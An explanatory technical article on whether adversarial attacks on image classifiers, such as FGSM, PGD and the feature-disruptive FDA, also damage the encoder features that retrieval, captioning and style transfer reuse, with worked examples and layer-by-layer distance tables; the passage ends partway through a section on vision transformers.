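# Do adversarial attacks on image classifiers also corrupt the features that other vision tasks use?

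## What does a classifier attack change, and what do other vision tasks take from the classifier?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. An adversarial attack changes the picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the classifier then returns the wrong class. Most studies of these attacks measure how often that happens.

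Many vision systems don't use the name a classifier gives an image, though. A program that finds similar photographs or writes captions often takes a classifier network, drops its last step and reads the numbers that the inner layers produce. Those numbers are the network's features, a description of the image that other software can use. An attack that changes the name might also ruin this description, or might leave most of it intact. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) asked in *FDA*, "Do deep features of adversarial samples retain usable clean sample information?" For the usual kinds of attack, they answered yes.

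Engineers often use the distance between two images' features to measure how different the images look. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this measure clearly flawed if two images that nobody can tell apart belong to completely different classes in the network's representation. They infer from a wrong label that the features are damaged, which follows only if the features have to change a great deal before the label does.

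### From pixels to a class name

A classifier network is a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it as F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₁. The layers apply from right to left, so the image enters at F₁ and the softmax outputs the class probabilities.

ResNet-50 is a common network trained to sort the ImageNet photo collection into 1,000 classes. It receives a photograph, say of a hound, as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as fur or an ear. The last of these layers outputs 2,048 numbers, called the pre-logits, which we call f. The encoder is everything up to this point.

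The rest of the network is the head, which is tiny by comparison. It computes 1,000 raw class scores, called logits, as z = Wf + b, where W has one row of weights and b has one constant for each class. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the label depends only on which logit is largest. If the logit is 12 for "hound" and 11 for "terrier", the network gives "hound" about 2.7 times the probability of "terrier", and shifting the difference between the two logits by slightly more than 1 in favor of "terrier" changes the label. The new label alone doesn't show whether the 2,048 feature values used to compute it changed a little or a lot.

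### How the standard attacks work

An attack changes a clean image x into an attacked image x′. It succeeds if x′ is within a distance ε of x and the classifier's largest logit for x′ belongs to a class other than the true one. The distance is usually the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Carlini and Wagner describe it as a budget that lets any number of pixels change, each by up to the limit. Ganeshan and colleagues use budgets of 4, 8 and 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, where 8 is about 3% of the range.

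The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to class y. The sign of each entry in the gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising that pixel value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only these signs and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This requires one backward pass through the network.

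Goodfellow and colleagues use a purely linear score, w · x, to explain why such small changes can matter. If the image has n values and the weights have average magnitude m, changing each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·m·n. With ε fixed, this shift grows with n. For the hound, n is 150,528, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because some of its changes raise the score and others lower it, so they cancel on average.

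FGSM is still a crude attack because it extrapolates from a single gradient. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), the classifier's error rate under FGSM on ImageNet is between about 63% and 69% for every budget from 2 to 32. Repeated small steps work much better. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) move each pixel by 1, recompute the gradient at the new image, and clip any pixel that has moved more than the budget ε from its original value. For a budget of 8, their rule gives ten steps, the same schedule that Ganeshan and colleagues use in most of their feature experiments.

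This procedure is projected gradient descent, PGD for short. The "projection" is the clipping:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π returns the image to the allowed set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point inside the budget. For a handful of small test images they repeated the attack from 100,000 such points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. "Better" means a higher classification loss, however. A PGD image is probably close to the worst case for the label, and the experiment gives no reason to think it is close to the worst case for the features.

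PGD needs an objective, and three versions come up throughout this literature:

- PGD-ML lowers the probability of the most likely class, the one the network chose for the clean image. Any other class will do as a replacement.
- PGD-LL raises the probability of the least likely class. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this target because ImageNet has so many similar classes that an attack can succeed by swapping one breed of sled dog for another. Aiming at the least likely class produces mistakes like a dog labelled as an airplane.
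- PGD-CW takes its objective from Carlini and Wagner and works on the logits directly. It shrinks the margin between the top class and the runner-up, z_ML − max z_i over all other classes i, until the margin turns negative.

Ganeshan and colleagues ran each version of PGD for five steps with a budget of 4 on ResNet-152, a deeper relative of the network above. PGD-ML changed the label of 99.5% of the images and PGD-CW changed 99.6%. PGD-LL changed 88.2%, because moving an image to the least likely class is harder. All of these are label attacks, meaning that their objectives contain only class scores, so they change the features only as a side effect. A feature attack instead has an objective defined on the features themselves.

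### What the other tasks read

Image retrieval uses features from the end of the encoder. Babenko, Slesarev and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Codes for Image Retrieval*, found that activations from a classifier's top layers work as search descriptors even when the network was trained on unrelated classes. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, attack a system in which a ResNet-50 turns the query photograph and every photograph in the database into vectors of 2,048 numbers. The system then ranks the database photographs by their cosine similarity to the query, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. In one of their datasets, which shows pedestrians, the network is trained on 751 people and the search covers 750 others. The system doesn't use the class scores, because the classes correspond only to people in the training set.

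Image captioning also uses late features. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) feeds the last hidden layer of a classification network to a language model, which writes the caption word by word. The language model receives the image once, before the first word. Vinyals and colleagues got worse results when they supplied it again at every word. All the caption's information about the image therefore comes from one vector, and an attack that corrupted this vector would leave the language model with only the patterns of wording it learned in training.

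Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a given painting, uses features from earlier layers of the network. The method in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) searches for an image whose features match the photograph's in one layer and whose feature statistics match the painting's in several. In VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers, *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016) uses the tenth for content and five layers ranging from the first to the thirteenth for style. Style transfer doesn't use the pre-logits, so damage that appears only at the very end of the encoder would not affect it, but could still ruin a caption.

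Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so it needs features tied to positions in the image and uses a grid of vectors instead of one summary vector.

### One public encoder, many users

Most developers download a public encoder instead of training their own, and either use it as it is or fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own task. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) runs classification, segmentation and retrieval on a single public encoder, DINOv2, and attacks captioning and question answering through the encoder inside another public model, PaliGemma. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that when several tasks share an encoder, a single attack is enough to affect them all, from retrieval to depth estimation. That attack targets the encoder's internals, so it shows that the tasks have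 a shared vulnerability, but not that an ordinary attack on the predicted label would exploit it.

How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the exact network, including its weights. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, use "grey-box" for any partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Here, "gray-box" has the narrower meaning used by Ganeshan and colleagues, in which the attacker has the public network the developers started from but not the fine-tuned version they deployed. In their captioning test, the encoder had been trained for two million more steps after the public release.

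Label attacks can lose most of their effect on a network other than the one they were computed for. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used iterated FGSM with a budget of 16 to compute attacks on a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.6% of the attacked images, while VGG-16, an older convolutional network, mislabelled 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, mislabelled 7.5%. A fine-tuned copy is much more similar to the original network than either of these is, but an attack could still work less well on it. When a captioner does well on gray-box attacked images, the features may have kept their information, or the perturbation may have been less effective on the fine-tuned encoder, and only a white-box test can distinguish the two explanations.

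### The scores

Each task has its own measure of attack success. For classifiers it is the fooling rate, which *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) defines as the proportion of images whose predicted label changes under the perturbation. The rate compares the network's predictions before and after the perturbation, so an image that the network already misclassified can still count toward it.

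Retrieval has two common scores. Recall@K is the share of queries with at least one correct match in the first K results. Mean average precision (mAP) uses the whole ranking. For each query, it averages the precision at every position where a correct match appears, and then it averages these values over all queries.

CIDEr, the main captioning score, measures how closely the word sequences in a generated caption match those in human-written captions, with more weight given to rare and informative phrases. It can exceed 100 because it is not a percentage. The standard segmentation score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by their combined area, counting the overlap once, and then averages the results over the classes.

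### Features that moved and features that still work

In the equation z = Wf + b, W and b stay fixed during an attack, so any change in the logits z must come from a change in the pre-logits f. A successful attack therefore always changes the pre-logits, which Zheng and colleagues use to explain why label attacks harm retrieval at all. The size of the change is usually measured by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity.

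The distance an attack moves the features is a poor guide to whether a task still works. Suppose a query photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to its correct match and 0.5 to the best wrong one, and an attack lowers these to 0.6 and 0.4. The search still ranks the right photograph first, even though the features have moved a long way. In a database of nearly identical birds, the two similarities might be 0.90 and 0.89, and a shift too small to stand out in any average could then put the wrong bird first. The distance also depends on how it is measured. Doubling every feature moves the vector a long way in Euclidean distance but leaves every cosine similarity unchanged.

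Whether features are usable also depends on what uses them. At a budget of 8, a person still sees the same hound, so the pixels still contain the information needed to recognize it. It is unclear how much of that information the encoder preserves, and in what form. A captioner with fixed weights might fail on the attacked features even if a new head trained on attacked images could still recover the hound from them.

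## Why might the label change while the features survive?

A classifier's final linear layer can give the same output for many different feature vectors. In ResNet-50, this layer computes the logits as z = Wf + b, where f is a vector of 2,048 features. The 1,000 rows of W span at most 1,000 dimensions, so the features can move in at least 1,048 others without changing any logit. If a label attack moves the features only within the span of those rows, the information in the other dimensions stays the same.

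*Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) proves a general version of this for linear layers. Any change to a layer's input is the sum of a "harmless" part, which the layer maps to zero, and a "harmful" part, which causes all of the change in the output. Both terms describe only the effect on that layer's output. A change to the pre-logits that is harmless to the classifier could still ruin an image search, because the search compares all 2,048 numbers.

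### Which way a label attack pushes the features

Let wᵢ be the row of W for class i. Zheng and colleagues derive how an attack pushes the features in a simple case where only one class score matters. Lowering the score of the most likely class (ML) pushes the features along −w_ML, and raising the score of the least likely class (LL) pushes them along w_LL.

The softmax brings in the other classes, because the probabilities have to add up to one. The cross-entropy loss for class y is J = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) − z_y, and differentiating it with respect to the features gives

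∇_f J = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ − w_y

where pᵢ is the current probability of class i. The three versions of PGD therefore push the features in these directions:

- PGD-ML pushes along Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ − w_ML, away from the most likely class's row and toward a weighted average of all the rows.
- PGD-LL pushes along w_LL − Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ.
- PGD-CW pushes along w_r − w_ML, where r is the runner-up.

All of these directions are combinations of rows of W. An attacker who cares only about the label gains nothing by changing the features in a direction orthogonal to every row.

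Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this reasoning on a network of two linear layers, which is simple enough that they could calculate the best attack exactly. The first layer compresses the input x to a few numbers, h = W_e x, and the second computes the logits from h. For a fixed Euclidean length, the input change that most increases the margin of class k over class j is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), where w_k and w_j are the second layer's rows of weights for those classes. PGD found almost the same change without using this formula. The cosine similarity between PGD's change and the calculated optimum was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions.

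In another experiment, one class's row was kept perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left the inputs belonging to that class unchanged. At least in a linear network, a label attack can therefore preserve information irrelevant to the two classes involved.

### A worked example

A simple classifier might have an encoder with four features and a head with two classes. If the head's weights are (1, 0, 0, 0) for "hound" and (0, 1, 0, 0) for "terrier", with no constants, the hound score is the first feature and the terrier score is the second. The head doesn't use the other two features, which might describe the lawn behind the dog and the way the dog is sitting.

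| Features | Hound score | Terrier score | Probability of "terrier" | Cosine similarity to the clean features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 4, 4), clean image | 3 | 2 | 27% | 1 |
| (2.4, 2.6, 4, 4), just past the boundary | 2.4 | 2.6 | 55% | 0.99 |
| (−3, 9, 4, 4), far past the boundary | −3 | 9 | over 99.99% | 0.55 |

The first attack changes the label but barely changes the direction of the vector. The second makes the classifier confidently wrong and moves the vector by a cosine distance of 0.45. Ganeshan and colleagues measured about the same distance in the pre-logits of real networks under label attacks. The last two features are unchanged, so a head that describes lawns would give the same answer as before, although the distance alone might suggest that nearly half of the description was gone.

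An image search might not do so well. Suppose its database contains the clean hound photograph and one of a terrier in a different setting, with features (2, 5, 1, 1). The query, with features (−3, 9, 4, 4), has a similarity of 0.55 to the hound and 0.76 to the terrier, so the search returns the terrier first. The query's features still contain the information about the setting, but the search compares all four numbers, and the two altered ones dominate the result.

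The example includes a value of −3, which a ResNet's pre-logits could not contain because they are averages of values already clipped at zero. The vector (0, 12, 4, 4) has no negative entries and gives the same margin of 12, with a similarity of 0.63.

### Signs of the same pattern in image classifiers

Real encoders are not linear, so the argument needs evidence from real networks. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for directions in pixel space that control a class score. For each class, they collected images very close to its decision boundary and computed the directions in which the boundary curves most. One direction for "frog" is a faint diamond striping. When they added it to a photograph of a deer, a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) labelled the deer a frog. The pattern worked almost regardless of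 the starting photograph.

They also found that the class score is approximately a sum of two functions, one that depends only on how much of the striping the image contains and one that depends on everything else in the image. An attack can therefore change the first without changing the second. The boundary is almost flat along most other directions in pixel space, and moving the image in those directions has very little effect on the label.

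Jetley and colleagues found that the directions in which a network is sensitive to attack are the same ones it uses to classify clean images correctly. This supports the geometric argument but also limits how much can survive, because the attack alters the network's evidence for the class itself. Information about the lawn and the pose might survive, but a captioner would have to name the animal from the altered evidence.

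*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) studies how attacks change the features in a layer of a convolutional network. It analyzes these changes with principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. A small subset of the directions accounts for most of the change. This is consistent with a label attack that pushes along a few combinations of rows. The result doesn't settle whether the features survive, because the clean image's most useful information could lie in those same directions.

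### How the features could suffer anyway

The attacker can change the features only by changing pixels. Let D be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixel values, and let g be the direction in which the objective pushes the features. The corresponding push on the pixels is Dᵀg. A small step along it changes the features by an amount proportional to DDᵀg, which usually doesn't point in the same direction as g. (PGD adds a further distortion by using only the signs of the gradient.) In the worked example, the pixel changes that raise the terrier feature might also lower the lawn feature, even though the lawn feature doesn't appear in the objective.

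Every layer adds side effects of this kind. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The directions for different concepts then have to overlap, so activating one concept slightly activates others. On ordinary images, the network can suppress these small false activations by subtracting a constant from each unit. An attacker can combine many of them until they exceed what the constant removes, and the excess then enters the next layer's input. The disturbance passes through dozens of layers before it reaches the pre-logits, and nothing in those layers restricts it to the rows of W.

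Some networks don't have the spare dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 logits from only 512 features. The rows of its final weight matrix can span the entire feature space, in which case any change to the features would change at least one logit. An attack that swaps one class for another still only needs to move the features along w_k − w_j, but doing so also changes the scores of other classes whose rows are not orthogonal to that direction.

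They measured this overlap in vision transformers. In one example, an attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They then tried to predict such side effects from the rows of W alone, leaving out the two classes directly involved. When the ten CIFAR-10 classes shared 2 features, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89. With 10 features it was 0.16, since the rows overlapped much less.

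A wide last layer doesn't guarantee much room either. In another version of the experiment, where the layer had 384 features, Stevinson and colleagues increased the weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The number of principal components needed to cover 95% of the variation in the features fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So the 1,048 free dimensions of ResNet-50 are only an upper limit on useful storage, because the encoder may store very little in them.

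How far the features move may also depend on what an attack does after it has changed the label. Suppose PGD-ML has already given "terrier" nearly all of the probability. The weighted average Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ is then almost equal to the terrier row, so the push becomes roughly w_terrier − w_hound and doesn't shrink as the attack continues. The loss is now roughly z_terrier − z_hound, which has no upper limit, so each remaining step widens that gap as far as the pixel budget allows. PGD-CW's loss stops improving once z_terrier exceeds z_hound. This is a reason to expect PGD-ML to move the features further, even though the two attacks had almost equal fooling rates on ResNet-152.

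### When a class collapses to a point

The most serious objection to the geometric argument concerns what the last layer contains before any attack. A classifier's training loss depends only on the class scores, so training has no direct reason to preserve the lawn or the pose. If training continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training images, a pattern called neural collapse can appear. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, describe its four parts:

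1. The features of all training images in a class converge to one point, the class mean.
2. The class means end up equally far from their common centre and separated by equal angles, which are as large as the number of classes permits. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.
3. Each row of W points in the same direction as the mean of its class, measured from the common centre.
4. The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

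In a completely collapsed network, the pre-logits of a hound photograph would identify its class and nothing else, so the third and fourth features in the worked example would have the same values for every hound photograph. A label attack might well leave those features untouched, but they would be of no use to any other task. The argument from free dimensions depends on the encoder storing information in those dimensions, which collapse removes.

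Su and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs (complete passes through the training images), then attacked them using ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8. The attacked features "leaped" from the mean of the true class to the neighbourhood of another class's mean, rather than stopping just past the boundary. When they grouped the attacked images by their new labels and averaged each group's features, the averages made only small angles with the clean class means. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8 left the collapsed arrangement almost intact.

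They call this result non-trivial because the attack only had to move the features away from the true class. It could have left them between the classes, where a new head might still recognize the hound. If the features in a collapsed network ended up near the terrier mean, however, most of the information available to another task would describe a terrier.

Real encoders probably fall well short of this extreme. Neural collapse describes training images, and Su and colleagues confirm an earlier finding that standard training does not produce it on test images, which are the ones that matter for a deployed system. Babenko and colleagues also showed that features from public ImageNet classifiers can be used to search photographs of unrelated classes, which would hardly be possible if the features held only a class name. Even in the CIFAR-10 experiments, attacked features were more scattered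 around the new class mean than clean features were. This scatter might preserve traces of the original image, or it might be useless noise.

Su and colleagues computed the mean features of each class at every layer and classified attacked images by the nearest mean. In the early layers, this method was right about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, while the attacked network itself was almost always wrong. The method lost its accuracy in later layers, so the result favours tasks that use earlier layers, such as style transfer.

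### Attacks that copy another image's features

Features might survive a label attack because the encoder is stable, meaning that no small change to the pixels could seriously damage them. Or the encoder may be fragile, but the label attack isn't aimed at the features. An attack aimed at the features, with a similar perturbation budget, can distinguish these explanations because it shows how much damage the attacker could have done.

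Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, built one of the first. They start with a source image I_s and choose a guide image I_g, which can show something entirely different. Then they search for an image I that solves

minimize ‖φ_k(I) − φ_k(I_g)‖₂² subject to ‖I − I_s‖_∞ < δ

where φ_k(I) stands for the features of I at layer k. To a person the result still looks like the source, because no colour value has changed by more than δ, but its features should be as close as possible to the guide's. The objective doesn't mention the class at all. With a budget of 10, they could see little or no trace of the guide in the attacked images.

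Their main test network was CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier whose last hidden layer, FC7, has 4,096 units. They attacked this layer using 100 random pairs of source and guide images. CaffeNet never assigned an attacked image to its source's class, and it assigned 95% of the attacked images to the guide's class. For several other networks, that figure was 97% to 100%.

At a budget of 10, the attack moved the image's FC7 features nearly all the way to the guide's. The remaining distance was on average 12% of the starting distance, compared with 32% at a budget of 5 and 5% at a budget of 25. In most cases the attacked image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the guide's class. An image search that used FC7 would have returned results for the guide.

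Features at the second convolutional layer were harder to move, and a budget of 10 still left 66% of the distance. Sabour and colleagues also reconstructed images from the features at several layers. Reconstructions from lower layers looked more like the source, while those from higher layers looked more like the guide. This agrees with the early-layer results of Su and colleagues, although their attack targeted the label.

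In the experiment, a pixel budget of 10 was enough to replace CaffeNet's final description of one photograph with that of another, so a small budget does not necessarily protect the features, at least in a network like this one. If the same features still contain information about the source image after a label attack, the reason must be the attack's objective.

Sabour and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack directly. For each layer, they took all the units that were active for the source, the attacked image or both, and computed the share that was active for both:

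| CaffeNet layer | Shared active units after a label attack | Shared active units after a feature attack |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 94% | 78% |
| Third convolutional layer | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 70% | 33% |
| FC7, just before the logits | 39% | 12% |

The label attack preserved more of the source's pattern at every layer, and more than three times as much at FC7. But the comparison favors this label attack, because it looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label and doesn't need to go far beyond the decision boundary, while the feature attack used as much of its budget as it needed. PGD, which keeps perturbing the image after the label has changed, would probably preserve less than 39%.

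After a feature attack, the FC7 features looked typical of natural images near the guide, both in how well a local statistical model explained them and in the directions from them to nearby points. But after the label attack, they did not fit the natural features around their nearest neighbour. A captioner can be expected to describe the guide fluently when it receives guide-like features. Its output is less predictable when the features are unlike any it was trained on.

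Linearity, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain label attacks, doesn't account for these results. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and solved the same problem, the resulting images closed no more than about 20% of the distance to the guide. The worked example, which treats features as numbers that an attack can shift in a straight line, is therefore a better model of changing a label than of replacing a whole description.

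Training doesn't seem to be the main cause of the weakness either. In an untrained copy of CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights, the attack also cut the distance to the guide at FC7 to 12% of its original value, with a budget of 10. But feature attacks can fail. When Sabour and colleagues attacked FC7 in a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognize photographic styles, the search often ended far from the guide, although attacking the same network's class scores worked easily. They suggest that fine-tuning may have distorted the features so much that Euclidean distance was no longer a useful objective.

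### Attacks that disrupt every layer

Copying a guide damages the original description by replacing it with another. FDA, the Feature Disruptive Attack that gave Ganeshan and colleagues' paper its title, has no guide. It tries to weaken whatever is strong in the clean image's features and strengthen whatever is weak, at every layer at once. For one layer it works as follows:

1. Run the clean image through the network and record the layer's activations. They form a grid of positions, with one value per channel at each position.
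2. At each position, compute the mean of the clean activations across all channels.
3. Put the activations above this mean in a "high" group and those below it in a "low" group. The groups depend only on the clean image, so they stay the same during the attack.
4. Run the current attacked image through the network. Compute the l2-norm of each group, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations.
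5. Take the logarithm of the low group's norm and subtract the logarithm of the high group's norm.

In symbols, if a is a clean activation, a′ the same activation in the attacked image, and m the clean mean at that position, the layer's term is

L = log ‖{a′ : a < m}‖₂ − log ‖{a′ : a > m}‖₂

The attack sums these terms over every non-linearity in the network and searches for the image within the pixel budget that maximizes the total. Each term is a difference of logarithms, which is the logarithm of a ratio, so it depends on the balance between the groups. Doubling all the activations in a layer would not change its term, and layers with large values don't automatically dominate the total.

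The four features from the worked example can represent four channels at one position. The clean values (3, 2, 4, 4) have a mean of 3.25. The two dog features are in the low group, which has a norm of 3.6, and the lawn and pose features are in the high group, which has a norm of 5.7. Using natural logarithms, L is −0.45. FDA can increase L by raising the first two values and lowering the last two. For example, changing the values to (5, 6, 1, 1) increases L to 1.71. The label changes to "terrier", and the lawn and pose features, which the label attack did not change, lose three quarters of their value.

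The cosine similarity between (5, 6, 1, 1) and the clean vector is 0.66, higher than the 0.55 for the strong label attack, even though FDA weakened two features that the label attack fully preserved. Ranking attacks by cosine distance can therefore make an attack that removes more information appear less damaging.

Although FDA's objective contains no class scores, it usually changes the label too. In the ResNet-152 test with a budget of 4, it changed the label of 97.7% of the images, slightly fewer than PGD-ML. On PNASNet-Large, a deeper network, the figures were 99.0% for FDA and 92.6% for PGD-ML. Ganeshan and colleagues attribute the weaker results of label attacks on deeper networks to vanishing gradients, in which the signal from the class scores fades on its way back to the pixels. FDA has a term at every non-linearity, so much of its signal takes a shorter path to the pixels.

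Other attacks also target features. Zheng and colleagues push a query's features toward the opposite of the original vector, and the task-agnostic attack on DINOv2 applies the same general approach to a large shared encoder. FDA is the most convenient feature attack to compare with label attacks because Ganeshan and colleagues ran both with identical budgets on the same networks. If a task still works after PGD but fails after FDA, the budget was large enough to destroy the features, and PGD's label objective left part of them intact.

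However, the damage FDA does is not an upper limit. FDA groups activations by assuming that high ones support the network's current prediction, but Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that some don't. They chose the mean across channels because it worked better than alternatives such as the median. An attack designed for a particular task could do more harm with the same perturbation budget, so a task that survives FDA may still be vulnerable.

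## How far do an attacked image's features move, layer by layer?

Ganeshan and colleagues compared how far PGD and FDA move the features of 1,000 images, giving every attack a budget of 8 and ten steps of size 1. They tested five ImageNet networks: VGG-16, ResNet-152, PNASNet-Large, Inception-V3 (whose blocks run filters of several sizes side by side) and Inception-ResNet-v2 (a similar design with shortcut connections).

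They measured the cosine distance between the clean and attacked features at each layer. At the pre-logits, they also measured a rank distance called the Normalized Rank Transformation (NRT) distance, which ranks the features by size in each image and averages how far each feature's rank shifts. A few very large values can dominate the cosine distance, but they count no more than the others in a ranking. If the ranks run from 0 to 100, as the word "normalized" suggests, shuffling the features at random would shift their ranks by about 33 on average.

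### Distances just before the class scores

Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu, in *Supplementary for FDA*, give the pre-logit distances for all five networks. These are the results for a budget of 8, with the cosine distance first and the rank distance in brackets:

| Network | PGD-CW | PGD-ML | PGD-LL | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.48 (18.3) | 0.64 (20.1) | 0.81 (23.3) | 0.95 (24.6) |
| ResNet-152 | 0.37 (13.6) | 0.49 (15.0) | 0.60 (16.3) | 0.81 (19.2) |
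| Inception-V3 | 0.41 (15.0) | 0.51 (16.1) | 0.49 (17.4) | 0.55 (19.0) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 0.41 (13.3) | 0.49 (14.8) | 0.48 (15.1) | 0.50 (16.2) |
| PNASNet-Large | 0.75 (23.6) | 0.81 (25.0) | 0.82 (25.7) | 0.85 (26.8) |

On three of the five networks, PGD-ML moves the pre-logits between 93% and 98% as far as FDA does, so an attack designed only to change the label moves the last features almost as far as one designed to disrupt them. The figure is lower on VGG-16 (67%) and ResNet-152 (60%). On ResNet-152, PGD-CW, another label attack, moves the pre-logits less than half as far as FDA does. PGD-ML moves PNASNet's pre-logits by 0.81, which is as far as FDA moves those of ResNet-152.

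Ganeshan and colleagues concede that label attacks seem to corrupt the pre-logits, but they rely on their task experiments to show that the information is still usable. Their captioning system uses Inception-V3, on which PGD-ML and FDA produce nearly equal cosine distances. If this distance were a good measure of how usable the features are, the two attacks should harm the captions about equally.

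The distances are also hard to interpret without a baseline. The pre-logits in these networks contain no negative values, so the cosine distance between them is at most 1. Two unrelated photographs would normally be less than 1 apart, because most features are at least slightly active in both. The tables don't include that distance, so a value of 0.49 might be half of it or most of it. They also don't include the distance that random noise with the same budget would cause.

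The features keep moving after the label has changed. With a budget of 4 and five steps, PGD-ML changed nearly all of ResNet-152's labels and moved the pre-logits by 0.33. Doubling both raised the fooling rate by only 0.4 percentage points but increased the distance to 0.49. PGD-CW moved the features less than PGD-ML on every network and at every budget, as its objective would suggest. Its distance on ResNet-152 still grew from 0.23 to 0.37, even though its fooling rate also had little room to rise. The version that Ganeshan and colleagues ran therefore seems to keep pushing the image some distance past the decision boundary.

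At a budget of 16, with 20 steps, FDA no longer produces the largest cosine distance on every network. PGD-LL moves the pre-logits by 0.54 on Inception-ResNet-v2 and by 0.87 on PNASNet, compared with 0.50 and 0.85 for FDA. Even PGD-ML narrowly passes FDA on Inception-ResNet-v2, at 0.51. But FDA has the largest rank distance in every case. This may be because PGD-LL drives the features of a single class to extreme values, which changes the direction of the whole vector but leaves the order of the other features closer to the original. Since the two measures rank the attacks differently, neither is enough on its own to show which attack does more damage.

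### Distances in earlier layers

The label attacks and FDA differ more in the middle of the network. On PNASNet, where both move the pre-logits almost equally far, Ganeshan and colleagues found that FDA moved the intermediate features much further than the label attacks did. They saw a similar trend in the other networks and at other budgets. FDA has an advantage here because its objective includes every layer. The gap still matters for tasks that use those layers, because a label attack does much less damage to them than is possible.

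Other work on convolutional networks also finds that the disturbance grows with depth. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) describes an earlier study in which clean and attacked features were typically very similar in the early layers, but in networks without a defence the similarity was close to zero by the final layer.

*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) compares clean and attacked features using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two sets of features arrange the same images. The two sets differed markedly in networks with standard training but stayed similar in networks trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. The large distances therefore come from standard training, and a network can learn to avoid much of the movement.

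An attack can harm an early layer even when it moves that layer's features only a small distance, because the rest of the network can amplify a small pattern that leaves the cosine similarity close to 1. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, retrained different portions of VGG and ResNet networks on clean and attacked images. Retraining only the high-level layers was not enough to make a network robust, and Siddiqui and Breuel associate the weakness with the low-level layers. For attacked images, the outputs of early layers differed statistically from those for clean images, in a way that kept the later layers from classifying them consistently.

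### The same measurements on vision transformers

The five networks from 2019 are all convolutional, but many newer encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps one vector per patch, plus a summary vector called the CLS token. The head usually computes the class scores from the CLS token.

Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, followed an attack through the 12 layers of ViT-base. They took five images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and paired each one with a randomly chosen target image. The attack then changed the original until its final CLS token matched the target's. For the resulting 500 pairs, they compared clean and attacked features layer by layer:

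- In layers 0 to 2, 80% to 100% of the patch vectors kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their clean versions.
- In layers 3 to 8, the attacked features gradually drifted away from the clean ones.
- In layers 9 to 11, the CLS token's similarity to the original dropped sharply and its similarity to the target rose.

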